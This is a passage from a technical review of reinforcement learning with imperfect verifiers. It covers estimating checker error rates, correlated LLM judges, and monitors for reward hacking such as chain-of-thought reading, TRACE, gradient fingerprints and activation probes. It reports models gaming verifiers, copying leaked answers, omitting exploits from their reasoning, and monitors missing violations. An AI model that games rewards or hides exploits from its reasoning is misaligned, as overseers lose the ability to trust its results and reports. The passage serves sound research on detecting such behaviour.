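Models also respond differently to the same J. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on a fixed share of questions. With 40% reversed, J is 0.2, but Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

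J may also affect more than the speed. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (ICML 2026) tested the prediction that more computation makes up for random errors. It trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K and varied the number of answers per prompt. The accuracy gap persisted, and extra computation brought sharply diminishing returns. False negatives lowered accuracy faster than false positives, whereas in the runs of Rad and colleagues, false positives did more damage at equal J. The theory itself predicts a lasting gap if training penalises drift from the original model, because the policy then settles at a point that depends on J.

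The height at which reward levels off looks more informative than the speed. If the model became always correct, its final reward would be 1 − FNR, but models rarely get that far. In one run, Egashira and colleagues had half of all correct answers rejected at random. The final reward of about 0.42 would suggest an FNR of 58% instead of the true 50%, because the model was still sometimes wrong. A perfect verifier and a model that is right 42% of the time would produce the same plateau. Checking the same answers repeatedly could separate these two cases, since the rejections were random.

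### Several fallible checkers

An engineer can also get extra verdicts by running each answer through different checkers. This can work even if every checker is deterministic, because the method needs a weaker kind of independence. Among wrong answers, those that one checker accepts must be no more likely than the rest to be accepted by another. Among correct answers, those that one checker rejects must be no more likely than the rest to be rejected by another.

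Two checkers are enough if neither ever rejects a correct answer. Suppose one test suite rejects 400 of 1,000 programs, a second rejects 300, and 240 fail both. The second suite caught 240, or 60%, of the 400 programs that the first had shown to be wrong. If it catches 60% of all wrong programs, its 300 rejections imply 500 wrong programs in total. The first suite rejected 400 of those and accepted the other 100, so its FPR is 20%. The middle row of the table at the start of the section is therefore the correct one.

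The second suite has also identified 60 of the 100 accepted errors by rejecting them. The other 40 are among the 540 programs that pass both suites, and the verdicts don't distinguish them from the correct ones.

If checkers can also reject correct answers, two checkers are not enough to estimate the error rates. Two checkers produce four patterns of acceptance and rejection, and because the shares of these patterns add up to 1, the shares give only three equations. The five unknowns are the share of answers that are correct and two error rates for each checker. Three checkers produce eight patterns, which give seven equations for seven unknowns.

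The solution uses the covariance of two checkers' verdicts, meaning how much more often both accept than they would if their verdicts were unrelated. Under independence, for checkers i and j it equals

C_ij = J_i · J_j · p_G(1 − p_G)

There is a similar quantity, T, for all three checkers: the average product of their verdicts' deviations from their own means. It equals J₁J₂J₃ · p_G(1 − p_G)(1 − 2p_G). Dividing its square by the three covariances makes every J cancel:

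T² / (C₁₂ · C₁₃ · C₂₃) = (1 − 2p_G)² / (p_G(1 − p_G))

Suppose that each covariance is 0.0784 and T is −0.0329. The left side is then 2.25, which gives p_G(1 − p_G) = 0.16, so p_G is either 0.8 or 0.2. The covariances then give each checker a J of 0.7 in the first case and −0.7 in the second. The two solutions differ only in that the labels "correct" and "wrong" are swapped. If we assume that the checkers are better than chance, the first solution is the right one, and their acceptance rate of 76% then implies an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10%. The method fails if the answers are all correct or all wrong, or if any checker has a J of zero.

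In 1979, Dawid and Skene published the standard method for fitting this model when observers judge the same cases and nobody knows the right answers. The method starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each observer's error rates against that guess. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is correct, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

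Unlike a known value of J, this gives information about individual answers. In the example, an answer that all three checkers accept has a 99.7% probability of being correct. The probability is 91% with two acceptances, 22% with one, and below 1% with none.

### When checkers share their mistakes

These probabilities depend entirely on the assumption that errors are independent, and the evidence is against that assumption for language-model judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority of 100 human annotators supplied the reference label. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would predict fewer than one such pair.

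Kohli turns the correlation into an effective number of judges. If k judges' errors have an average pairwise correlation of r, their average vote is as noisy as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18. However many similar judges one adds, the number can never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The practical effect was largest when all nine judges agreed. In those cases they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Across all pairs, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and a predicted rate of about 94% for a majority vote of independent judges.

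Some of those "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But Kohli found a similar result on a set of paired responses with fixed reference labels, where the nine judges had an effective number of 1.99. Choosing judges from different developers did not help much either. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined judges from different developers, and using one judge per developer gave an effective number of 1.93.

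Other panels of judges were also worth far fewer independent votes than they had members. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels the attributes of products sold online, reports that 21 combinations of judge and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The panel still outperformed each of its members, so combining correlated judges can help. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten openly available judges were worth 3.51 independent votes.

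The method of Dawid and Skene can do worse than a majority vote when applied to such judges. On Kohli's main dataset it scored 70.7%, compared with 72.0% for the majority vote. On the most favorable of four datasets it scored 89.5% against 88.7%, which closed about a tenth of the gap between the majority vote and voting by independent judges. The algorithm treats the judges' shared mistakes as agreement on the truth, so it gives the most weight to the judges that make them.

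A gap shared by every test suite can distort the estimated error rates more than the labels. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 programs are correct and every suite accepts them. Another 100 return the lower of the two middle values as the median of an even-length list, and every suite accepts them because none tests such a list. The remaining 400 are wrong in other ways, and each suite independently and wrongly accepts 10% of them.

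| | Truth | Estimate from the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| FPR of each suite | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Error share among one suite's accepted programs | 22% | 6% |

The estimate fits the data perfectly but is wrong, because the method treats the programs that all the suites accept as the correct ones. In the verdicts, 600 programs always pass and the other 400 pass each suite 10% of the time, which is exactly what independent checkers with an FPR of 10% would produce if 600 programs were correct. Adding a fourth suite gives more equations than unknowns, which normally makes it possible to test the independence assumption. Here the test would detect no problem, however many suites with the same gap were added.

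Shared blind spots have the same result for two suites that never reject correct programs. If all 300 of the second suite's rejections in the earlier example had been among the first suite's 400, the second suite would seem to catch 75% of wrong programs. The estimated total would be 400 wrong programs, and the first suite would appear to catch all of them.

Training can make shared mistakes more common. Gupta and Joshi describe methods that use no separate verifier and reward whichever answer the model gives most often. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. The votes all came from one model, so training it towards the majority answer also made the votes more alike.

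Some methods are meant to model the dependence between judges instead of assuming they are independent. CARE, which Gupta and Joshi review, allows for hidden factors that affect several judges at once, and it beat majority voting on most benchmarks. Using it still requires identifying which shared factor is correctness and which is a common bias, such as a preference for long answers. Verdicts alone are not enough to tell them apart, because both make judges agree. Kohli could measure the correlation between judges' errors only because every item had human labels.

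## Signals from the model's reasoning, gradients and internal activity

Extra checkers judge the finished answer, whereas a monitor can examine how the model produced it. When a model is rewarded because of a flaw in the verifier, its reasoning, gradients and internal activity may differ from those of a model that solves the problem. If the difference is consistent, a monitor could use it to identify individual wrong answers that the verifier accepted.

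Roger and others posed this task in 2023 with a set of benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering. In each example, several measurements indicate whether some outcome occurred, but sometimes they are all positive only because something interfered with them. The detector is given a trusted set of examples without interference and has to distinguish real positives from fake ones in the rest. The methods they tried beat simple baselines on most of the benchmarks but were far from solving them. Newer monitors for reasoning models are designed for the same task but replace the trusted set with something easier to obtain, such as the model as it was before training or a few dozen inspected answers.

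The newer papers use "hacking" to describe two things they detect. In some tests, it means wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and in others, it means right answers that the model copies from a leak in the prompt. The verifier makes no errors when it accepts copied answers, so p_H is zero in those tests, even though the model has not learned to solve the problem. A detector that finds copied answers may not find wrong ones.

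### Reading the written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The simplest monitor is a second language model that reads the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer, and judges whether the first model cheated. *CoT Monitoring* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of monitor on OpenAI's o3-mini in coding tasks. It could be far more effective than a monitor that saw only actions and outputs, even when the monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than o3-mini.

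The monitor contributes its own knowledge of the task and a description of what cheating looks like. Its advantage over reading the answer alone depends on the model writing down what it is doing, and models often don't. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers gave models hints about test questions and checked whether their written reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), when Anthropic rewarded the models for wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often made up a justification for the answer instead of mentioning the hint.

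Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, measured how common such silent exploits become when the verifier rewards wrong answers. Their prompts contained cues, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, and training rewarded the wrong answer that the cue suggested. After ordinary reinforcement learning, 88% of responses exploited a cue without mentioning it, compared with 6% when Turpin and colleagues first trained the model to acknowledge cues. After reinforcement learning, the model mentioned the influence of cues 94% of the time with this preparation, compared with 10% without it. The preparation makes exploits visible but doesn't by itself make them rarer. The model also has nothing to acknowledge when a wrong answer passes the verifier and the prompt contains no cue.

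More text can also mislead a monitor. Exame describes a simulated security test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra breaking the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Nobody has explained the difference, and OpenAI has not published the number of records. The institute warns that models from one family may share blind spots, which is also why panels of judges are worth so few independent votes.

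### A penalty on the written reasoning at Google

A monitor that can find shortcuts in a model's written reasoning could also be used to penalise the model for them. Google has published figures from a small training run in which this happened by accident, because a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Dragan and Popa (2026) describe it in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and the details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

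During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more frequent. Someone tracking only the wording would have missed this increase and concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

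Direct pressure on a model's reasoning may not be the only reason it fails to mention an exploit. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a replication with open models, reports models that exploited the reward while their reasoning described a genuine attempt at the problem. This happened in runs with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

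*Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes passages in which Google counts monitoring of written reasoning among its most effective techniques and says it avoids using the monitors' output as a training signal. This policy limits what a trainer can do with a successful monitor. The trainer can repair the verifier in response to what the monitor flags, but taking the reward away from every flagged answer could make the monitor less reliable.

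### TRACE: how early the model has its answer

A monitor need not rely on what the model admits. TRACE, from Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, starts from the idea that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem. A model that exploits one should therefore have an acceptable answer early, however much it goes on to write. The procedure is:

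1. Take a response and cut its working off at several points, such as 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length.
2. At each cut, make the model answer immediately. For maths, sample five answers.
3. Run these answers through the verifier and record the fraction that it accepts.
4. Plot the fraction against the position of the cut. The area under the curve is the TRACE score.
5. Flag the response if its score is higher than the average score of the model before training.

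Suppose the verifier accepts 0%, 0%, 20%, 40% and 100% of the answers at five evenly spaced points in the working, the last at its end. The average, a rough substitute for the area, is 0.32. If the model has found a loophole, the fractions might be 80% at the first point and 100% at the other four, which average 0.96.

One of the tests includes wrong answers that the verifier actually accepted. Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained models on maths problems with a verifier that accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. In one response, the working concluded that n = 22, and the model then answered −22. The working looked like an ordinary attempt, so it gave a monitor little evidence of the exploit. But the trained models already gave negative answers when forced to answer early, so their TRACE scores were high. The researchers labelled the responses using a verifier without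 the loophole.

The researchers report detection as F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged responses that are hacks) with recall (the share of hacks that the monitor flags). When half of the training problems had the negative-number loophole, TRACE quickly exceeded an F1 of 0.8, and a monitor that read the working, a 72-billion-parameter language model, did worse. In another test, where the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number, TRACE came close to 1.0 and the reading monitor levelled off near 0.7. On code with a leaked solution, TRACE reached about 0.6 and the reading monitor stayed below 0.1.

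The F1 from such a test does not apply to a run with a different error share. A detector that flags 80% of hacks and 20% of honest answers would have a precision, recall and F1 of 0.8 on an even mix. Of the earlier 60 accepted answers, it would flag about 10 of the 12 wrong ones and about 10 of the 48 correct ones, so its precision would be 0.5 and its F1 0.62. If only 7% of accepted answers were wrong, about three in four flags would be false.

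Wang, Joshi and colleagues also tried to use TRACE to discover a loophole. They divided responses into two groups by score and asked a language model how the groups differed. It correctly identified the disguised answers, but they had already told it in the prompt that hacking cases typically have hints at the start of the question. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method would uncover a loophole nobody suspected.

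The method needs problems that require written reasoning, because a model can answer 17 × 6 correctly at once and will get a high score for it. Multiple-choice questions are also a problem because the model can guess. Training can teach a model to keep writing long after it has the answer, which raises its score on honest responses. And if the model already exploited the loophole before training, the threshold is too high. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest setting the threshold on problems believed to have no loophole, but someone would have to find those problems without relying on the verifier.

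Shortcuts that take some work can be easier to catch by reading the model's reasoning. When the researchers disguised a leaked answer of 12 as 3 × 3 + 3, the model took longer to learn the exploit. To use it, the model had to write out the calculation, which the monitor reading its reasoning could detect.

### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, look at how the model's parameters would have to change to make a response more likely. The scores s_G and s_H in Moya and colleagues' formula are averages of such gradients over correct answers and accepted errors. Gradient fingerprinting relies on something stronger than a difference between the two averages, namely that the gradients of individual responses fall into separate groups. It works as follows:

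1. Select the five layers of the model that change its internal representation the most.
2. Attach a small set of extra parameters to each, and calculate the gradient of the response's log-probability with respect to those parameters.
3. Compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers with a random projection, and scale it to a fixed length. The result is the response's fingerprint.
4. Split the fingerprints into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
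5. Inspect the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group, and label as "hacking" the group that looks worse.
6. Score every other response by its distance to the two centres.

A strong language model stood in for the human inspector. It received no information about the loophole.

The tests covered maths and code with leaked answers, and multiple-choice logic questions. On code, fingerprints had an F1 of around 0.8, compared with 0.6 for TRACE and 0.1 for a monitor that read the working. On logic, they also had an F1 of around 0.8, compared with 0.6 for TRACE and 0.4 for the monitor. On maths, fingerprints scored 0.77 after five training steps, while clustering the text of the responses scored 0.58. The final answers were right in all three tests, so none measured how well fingerprints find wrong answers.

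Inspection could have told a trainer which group was better, but the trainer would have badly underestimated how many hacks remained. On code, the inspecting model judged 94% to 100% of the responses it saw from the better group to be honest. Wang, Pham and colleagues then checked the groups by replacing the leaked solution with a wrong one and seeing whether the model still succeeded. By that test, only 55% to 59% of the better group was honest, compared with about 9% of the other group.

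The researchers also used the scores to choose data for further training. They stopped a run before hacking dominated, collected responses with correct final answers, filtered them, and fine-tuned the model on what was left. The table gives accuracy on problems where exploiting the leak did not count as success. The logic questions had no leak, so their figures are ordinary test accuracy.

| Training | Maths | Code | Logic |
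|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompts throughout | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |
| Leaks or guessing, no intervention | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Model at the stopping point | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuned after filtering with TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuned after filtering with fingerprints | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

Fingerprints gave the best result each time, although some margins were small. On the 440 maths problems, they beat TRACE by about nine problems. On code, accuracy on prompts that still contained the leak fell from 49.5% at the stopping point to 32.8%, while true accuracy rose. This is close to selective control, because the model relied less on the leak without losing ability.

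The method works poorly when one type of response dominates. On maths, F1 fell to 0.16 at step 20, when more than 90% of responses were hacks, because k-means tends to divide data more evenly. The monitor is therefore least useful when most responses are already hacks, though by then reading a few of them might be enough to reveal the problem. On logic, a third cluster appeared later in training and made the division into two less accurate.

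### Monitors trained on known hacks

A third source of evidence is the model's activations, the numbers its layers pass forward as it processes each token. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, 2026) trained a monitor on these activations using examples of known hacking. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on ordinary instructions and another on the School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of responses that game the evaluation of harmless tasks.

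They then ran both copies and recorded the activations in the last four layers. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, converted each token's activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier to estimate from these features the probability that a token came from the copy trained on hacks. The monitor averages these probabilities over all tokens and layers of a new response and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5.

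Wilhelm and colleagues tested the monitor on held-out copies whose training data contained between 5% and 90% hacking examples. F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 across Qwen, Llama and Falcon models with seven or eight billion parameters. GPT-4o labelled the finished responses, so these scores measure how well the monitor agrees with GPT-4o and don't show whether it detects hacks that GPT-4o misses. The monitor can run while the model is still writing, but the signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's.

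The classifier's training labels record which copy of the model produced a token, not whether a response was wrong. The classifier could therefore learn to detect any habit that separates the two copies, including habits that also appear in honest responses. All the hacking examples came from one dataset, and none of the copies had learned to exploit a verifier during RLVR. The monitor should do worst on exploits unlike its examples. For example, a model that puts a minus sign in front of its answers may have little in common internally with one that stuffs essays with keywords.

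### What each monitor assumes about wrong answers

These results are compatible with the proof that the training record alone cannot reveal which accepted answers are wrong. TRACE is the clearest example, because its scores come only from the model and the verifier and would stay the same if the correct and wrong labels of all the accepted answers were swapped. TRACE worked in the tests because the researchers had made wrong or copied answers easier to reach than honest ones. If correct answers had been easier to reach, the same scores would have flagged them as wrong.

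Gradient fingerprints come even closer to the situation in the proof. After clustering, the trainer has two groups and cannot tell which is worse, as with the assignments c1 and c2. The trainer finds out by inspecting 32 responses. This small amount of outside information is enough only if the groups correspond to right and wrong answers. K-means would also produce two groups if the main difference between responses were their language or the type of problem.

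Activation monitors use examples of known hacks as their source of information beyond the verifier's rewards, and they work only if new hacks resemble those examples. Monitors that read the model's reasoning use the reader's knowledge of the task instead, and they depend on the model describing what it did. These assumptions may hold in a particular run, but the verifier's rewards can't confirm that they do, so a trainer needs some trusted labels from that run before treating a score as the probability that an answer is wrong.

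### Wrong answers that involve no shortcut

All these methods look for signs that a model got its answer in an unusual way, but many wrong answers involve nothing unusual. Program C from the median example returns the lower middle value when the task calls for the average. A model might write it after reasoning sensibly about sorting the list and finding the middle but overlooking lists of even length, so its reasoning would contain no exploit. Cutting that reasoning short should give about the same TRACE score as for the correct program A, since both need the same steps until the end. A classifier trained on keyword stuffing probably wouldn't flag program C either.

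A monitor that reads the working might still detect the missing case. But it would then be checking the solution as another model judge, with the usual leniency and shared mistakes of such judges. This already happens to some extent. In one of the maths tests with leaked answers, Wang, Joshi and colleagues found that their reading monitor relied mostly on logical errors in the working.

None of the detection experiments above used ordinary wrong programs that pass weak tests. The closest evidence comes from the fingerprint study's logic questions, which had no planted loophole. A response counted as a "hack" if it chose the right option but GPT-5 judged its reasoning faulty. Fingerprints detected these hacks with an F1 between 0.77 and 0.83, so ordinary mistakes may leave some trace in the gradients. This score is hard to interpret because 226 of 258 responses in one early sample were hacks,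 and flagging every response would have given an F1 of 0.93. The filtering result is more informative. Fine-tuning on responses selected by fingerprints gave 53.5% accuracy, compared with 48.3% for a random selection, a difference of about 12 questions out of 230.

Even so, the reasoning in those responses had faults that GPT-5 objected to. The reasoning behind program C can be correct at every step and fail only because it omits a case. If most of the accepted errors in a run are like that, all of these monitors could fail to flag the run even at an error share of 20%.

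## Held-out tests and stricter second checkers

Program C may leave no useful trace in the model's reasoning, gradients or activations, but it fails if someone adds a test with an even-length list. A second checker applies this kind of extra check to every answer that the verifier accepts.

### What a second verdict proves

Call the second checker R2. It never supplies a reward, and suppose for now that, like R, it accepts every correct answer. Anything that R2 rejects is then wrong. Here is how the two might judge the 100 answers from the first section, of which R accepted 60, including 12 wrong ones:

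| | R2 accepts | R2 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R accepts | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| R rejects | 6 | 34 | 40 |

The 9 answers that pass R and fail R2 are proven errors, and the trainer can identify each one. The verifier is therefore rewarding wrong answers, and in this sample p_H is at least 0.09 and q is at least 15%. The 6 answers that only R2 accepts are also wrong, because R rejected them, but they earn no reward.

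The 51 answers that pass both checkers are as ambiguous as before. Three of them are wrong, but the verdicts don't show which three, or that any are wrong. Together, the two checkers amount to a single verifier that accepts an answer only if both do. This verifier never rejects a correct answer, so the proofs of Moya and colleagues still apply with it in place of R. If the 60 answers are all different, the second checker cuts the number of ways to label them that are compatible with the verdicts from 2⁶⁰ to 2⁵¹.

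A second checker can therefore prove that some accepted answers are wrong, but not that the rest are right. If R2 had rejected none of the 60, that could have meant either that R made no mistakes on them or that R2 missed every one.

All this depends on R2 never rejecting a correct answer. If it sometimes does, some of the 9 answers may be correct, and somebody has to examine them.

### Rescoring training answers and testing on new tasks

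To fill in a table like this one, the trainer runs R2 on the answers that earned reward during training. Trainers more often run R2 on a benchmark of tasks kept out of training and report the model's accuracy. That accuracy is an average over other tasks, so the trainer can't tell from it which rewarded answers were wrong.

The gap between training reward and held-out accuracy is also hard to interpret. Suppose the average reward on training tasks is 0.60 and held-out accuracy is 0.50. The 10-point gap could come from wrong answers that the verifier accepted, but the held-out tasks might be harder, or the model might have memorised some of the training tasks. Training a second copy of the model against R2 and comparing both copies on the same held-out tasks removes these other explanations. The result is still one overall gap between the two copies, and it can be close to zero while the verifier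 still rewards wrong answers.

### One model, two test suites

Zhang ran this comparison in 2026 with a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct. In one arm, the reward came from the original MBPP tests, and in the other, from the much more numerous extra tests in MBPP+. Both arms used the same 250 tasks, the same five random seeds and 400 steps of GRPO. Zhang preregistered the tasks, the number of runs and the main predictions. Zhang also decided in advance that the weak tests would count as doing no serious harm if they lowered held-out accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points on average.

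Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model before training and ran both test suites on them. A task's "leakiness" is the fraction of programs that fail the extra tests among those that pass the original ones. If 10 of the 16 programs pass the original tests and 4 of those 10 fail the extra ones, the leakiness is 0.4.

This audit predicted well where the weak tests would reward programs that the extra tests reject. Across 216 tasks, the rank correlation between a task's leakiness and the share of its rewarded programs that failed the extra tests during training was 0.80, or 0.79 after controlling for task difficulty. On the 77 tasks that the audit marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The audit scored 74 tasks as clean that programs sampled during training later showed to be leaky, since 16 samples are often too few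 to turn up an uncommon mistake.

However, both measurements in that correlation rely on the extra tests. If an extra test wrongly rejects correct programs, the task looks leaky both before and during training. The audit predicts where the two suites will disagree, but it doesn't show which suite is wrong.

The arm trained on the weak tests collected 8.37 points more reward than the arm trained on the extra tests. Zhang scored both arms on 292 held-out tasks, using the extra tests. The arm trained on the extra tests led by 0.20 points, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points, half the preregistered margin. Both arms also outperformed the untrained model. A trainer who watched only held-out accuracy would have seen no sign of a problem in the weak-test run, even though about 15% of the programs rewarded in that run failed the extra tests.

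That share barely moved, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Zhang concludes that the weak tests mostly rewarded mistakes the model was already making and did not teach it new ones. Samples from the untrained models support this. Each of the 11 tasks with the most persistent errors had a characteristic wrong output. On 9 of them, that output was at least as common before training as after it, among wrong programs that passed the original tests. On the most affected task, all 55 wrong programs that were rewarded were different, so the model had not settled on one exploit. The share also didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other small models, though the runs for one of them could easily have missed a rise of about four percentage points.

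These results do not rule out harm from weak tests in larger models or longer tasks. The experiment could not reliably detect a held-out gap between 0.2 and 1.5 points, and an average can hide damage to particular tasks. On the 47 held-out tasks whose own tests were leaky, the arm trained on the extra tests scored 1.6 points higher. However, Zhang made that comparison after seeing the data, and with a second model the same arm scored 1.4 points lower.

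### The second checker's own mistakes

Only about half of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were proven errors, as the first section noted, because the tests themselves had faults. Zhang's first two attempts to check the labels on small samples failed. In the first, 8 of 24 verdicts depended on peculiarities of the tests rather than on the code. In the second, 6 of 20 programs labelled wrong were not wrong.

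Zhang then wrote explicit rules for when a failure should not count against a program, and applied them to all 2,821. Under the first version of the rules, 68.84% of the programs were wrong. As Zhang found more faults in the extra tests, the figure fell to 59.91% and finally to 47.57%. Some of the faults were:

- One task asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters. MBPP+ takes its expected outputs from a reference solution that has a bug, so it demands 0 for "Aaa", where the right answer is 1. A correct program fails 48 of the 102 tests.
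- Another task asks whether the brackets in an expression balance. The extra tests include an empty string, which the task does not mention. For 60 of the 81 flagged programs, this was the only failure.
- A third task defines a function for whole numbers, but three of the extra tests pass it decimals. Zhang cleared all 97 flagged programs.

The final figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%, because the flagged programs cluster in a limited number of tasks. In the two other model families, 45% and 63% of flagged programs were wrong.

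About 15% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests and about half of those were wrong, so roughly 7% of rewarded programs were wrong. This is a minimum for q, because it leaves out wrong programs that pass both suites. Only part of the 8.37-point difference in reward came from rewarding wrong code, because the arm trained on the extra tests also lost reward whenever a faulty test rejected a correct program.

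The extra tests are not strictly harder than the originals, either. On 313 of the 378 tasks, the two suites have no test in common. Across all of Zhang's runs trained on the extra tests, 987 of 70,431 rewarded programs failed the original tests. These programs fall in the lower left cell of the table, where only the second checker accepts. A trainer who replaced the original tests with the extra ones would reward them. Requiring programs to pass both suites would prevent that, but it would also reject every correct program that either suite wrongly rejects.

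### Which errors to repair first

Zhang's accepted errors stayed level for 400 steps, while the "python" loophole in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic problems took over completely. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest that the outcome depends on how many prompts there are for which the verifier accepts the same wrong answer.

Li and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on 64 single-digit multiplications with 100 possible answers, which let them calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, the verifier always accepted the right product and exactly one wrong answer, but they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. The error share, averaged over problems, was about 13% before training. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced the error share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems shared one, the error share ended at 16% on average,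 ranging from 2% to 56% across ten runs, and accuracy was 84% instead of 97%. At three times the learning rate, the error share in the fully shared condition rose by 60 points on average.

This happens because all the problems use the same parameters. Each problem that accepts a given wrong answer makes the model more likely to give it on every problem, and each problem that rejects it makes the model less likely to do so. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own parameters, the number of problems that shared the answer no longer mattered.

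This could explain Zhang's flat rate. The gaps in MBPP's tests differ from task to task, so a particular slip usually earns reward on one task and loses it on others, whereas the word "python" earned reward on every sum. Li and colleagues offer the idea only as a hypothesis about why earlier studies disagree, and their model is far smaller than any language model in use. Still, the idea implies that a trainer with a list of proven errors should first fix those that the model already makes across many prompts. In Li's experiments, two repairs to the verifier that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart.

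### Rewriting the task

For some tasks, researchers can build a second checker that never rejects a correct answer. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues built one in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) for puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to write a logical rule that separates them. A good rule might be "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual verifier checks only whether the rule labels the given trains correctly, so it also accepts a list such as "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound".

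Their test rechecks each answer after renaming every train and car but leaving colors, lengths and other attributes unchanged. The rule "has a red car" is still correct, but a list that mentions train0 no longer matches anything. A rule about attributes can't depend on the names, so an answer that passes the original check and fails the renamed one is a proven error. The test also catches disguised lists, such as one from GPT-5 that looked like a general rule about cars but named each eastbound train's car individually.

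Helff and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 puzzles of increasing difficulty. On the 250 hardest, GPT-5 nano gave 184 answers that passed only the usual verifier, and it properly solved about 3% of the puzzles. The usual verifier would therefore have accepted about 77% of its answers, and at least 96% of those accepted would have been wrong. The full GPT-5 gave one such answer on the same 250 puzzles and solved half of them. Across all 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 mini gave none at low reasoning effort and more than 80 at high effort. The models that Helff and colleagues believe were trained without RLVR gave none. The developers of the closed models have not confirmed how they trained them, but a controlled experiment also links such answers to RLVR.

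In that experiment, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps. The first was rewarded using the usual check. Its score on the renamed puzzles rose alongside the reward for about half the run and then levelled off, and by the end the gap between the two was about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. The second copy was rewarded using the renamed check, and no gap appeared. Using the renamed check as the reward removes the loophole, but it also makes R2 part of the verifier, so R2 can no longer serve as independent evidence about that run.

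The renaming test catches only answers that depend on names. A long rule that described each eastbound train by its combination of attributes would pass both checks without capturing any general pattern. Programming has similar transformations, but each one catches only errors that make the output change in the wrong way. Multiplying every number in a list by ten should multiply the median by ten, but program C passes that test too if all the lists still have odd lengths.

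### Panels of stronger judges

When no program can check an answer, the second checker may be a group of stronger language models. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied models trained to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that a good answer should meet. During training, one language model decided which criteria the answer met. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judge the same criteria, and counted a criterion as wrongly credited only if all three judged that the answer did not meet it.

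At each checkpoint they took the criteria that the training verifier had not credited 25 steps earlier and now did. They then measured what share of these new credits the panel rejected:

| Training verifier | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rises from 39% to 65% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

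With the weak verifier, most of the new credits the model was getting by the end were undeserved, according to the panel. These figures cover only new credits, so they don't directly measure the share of all credits that were mistaken.

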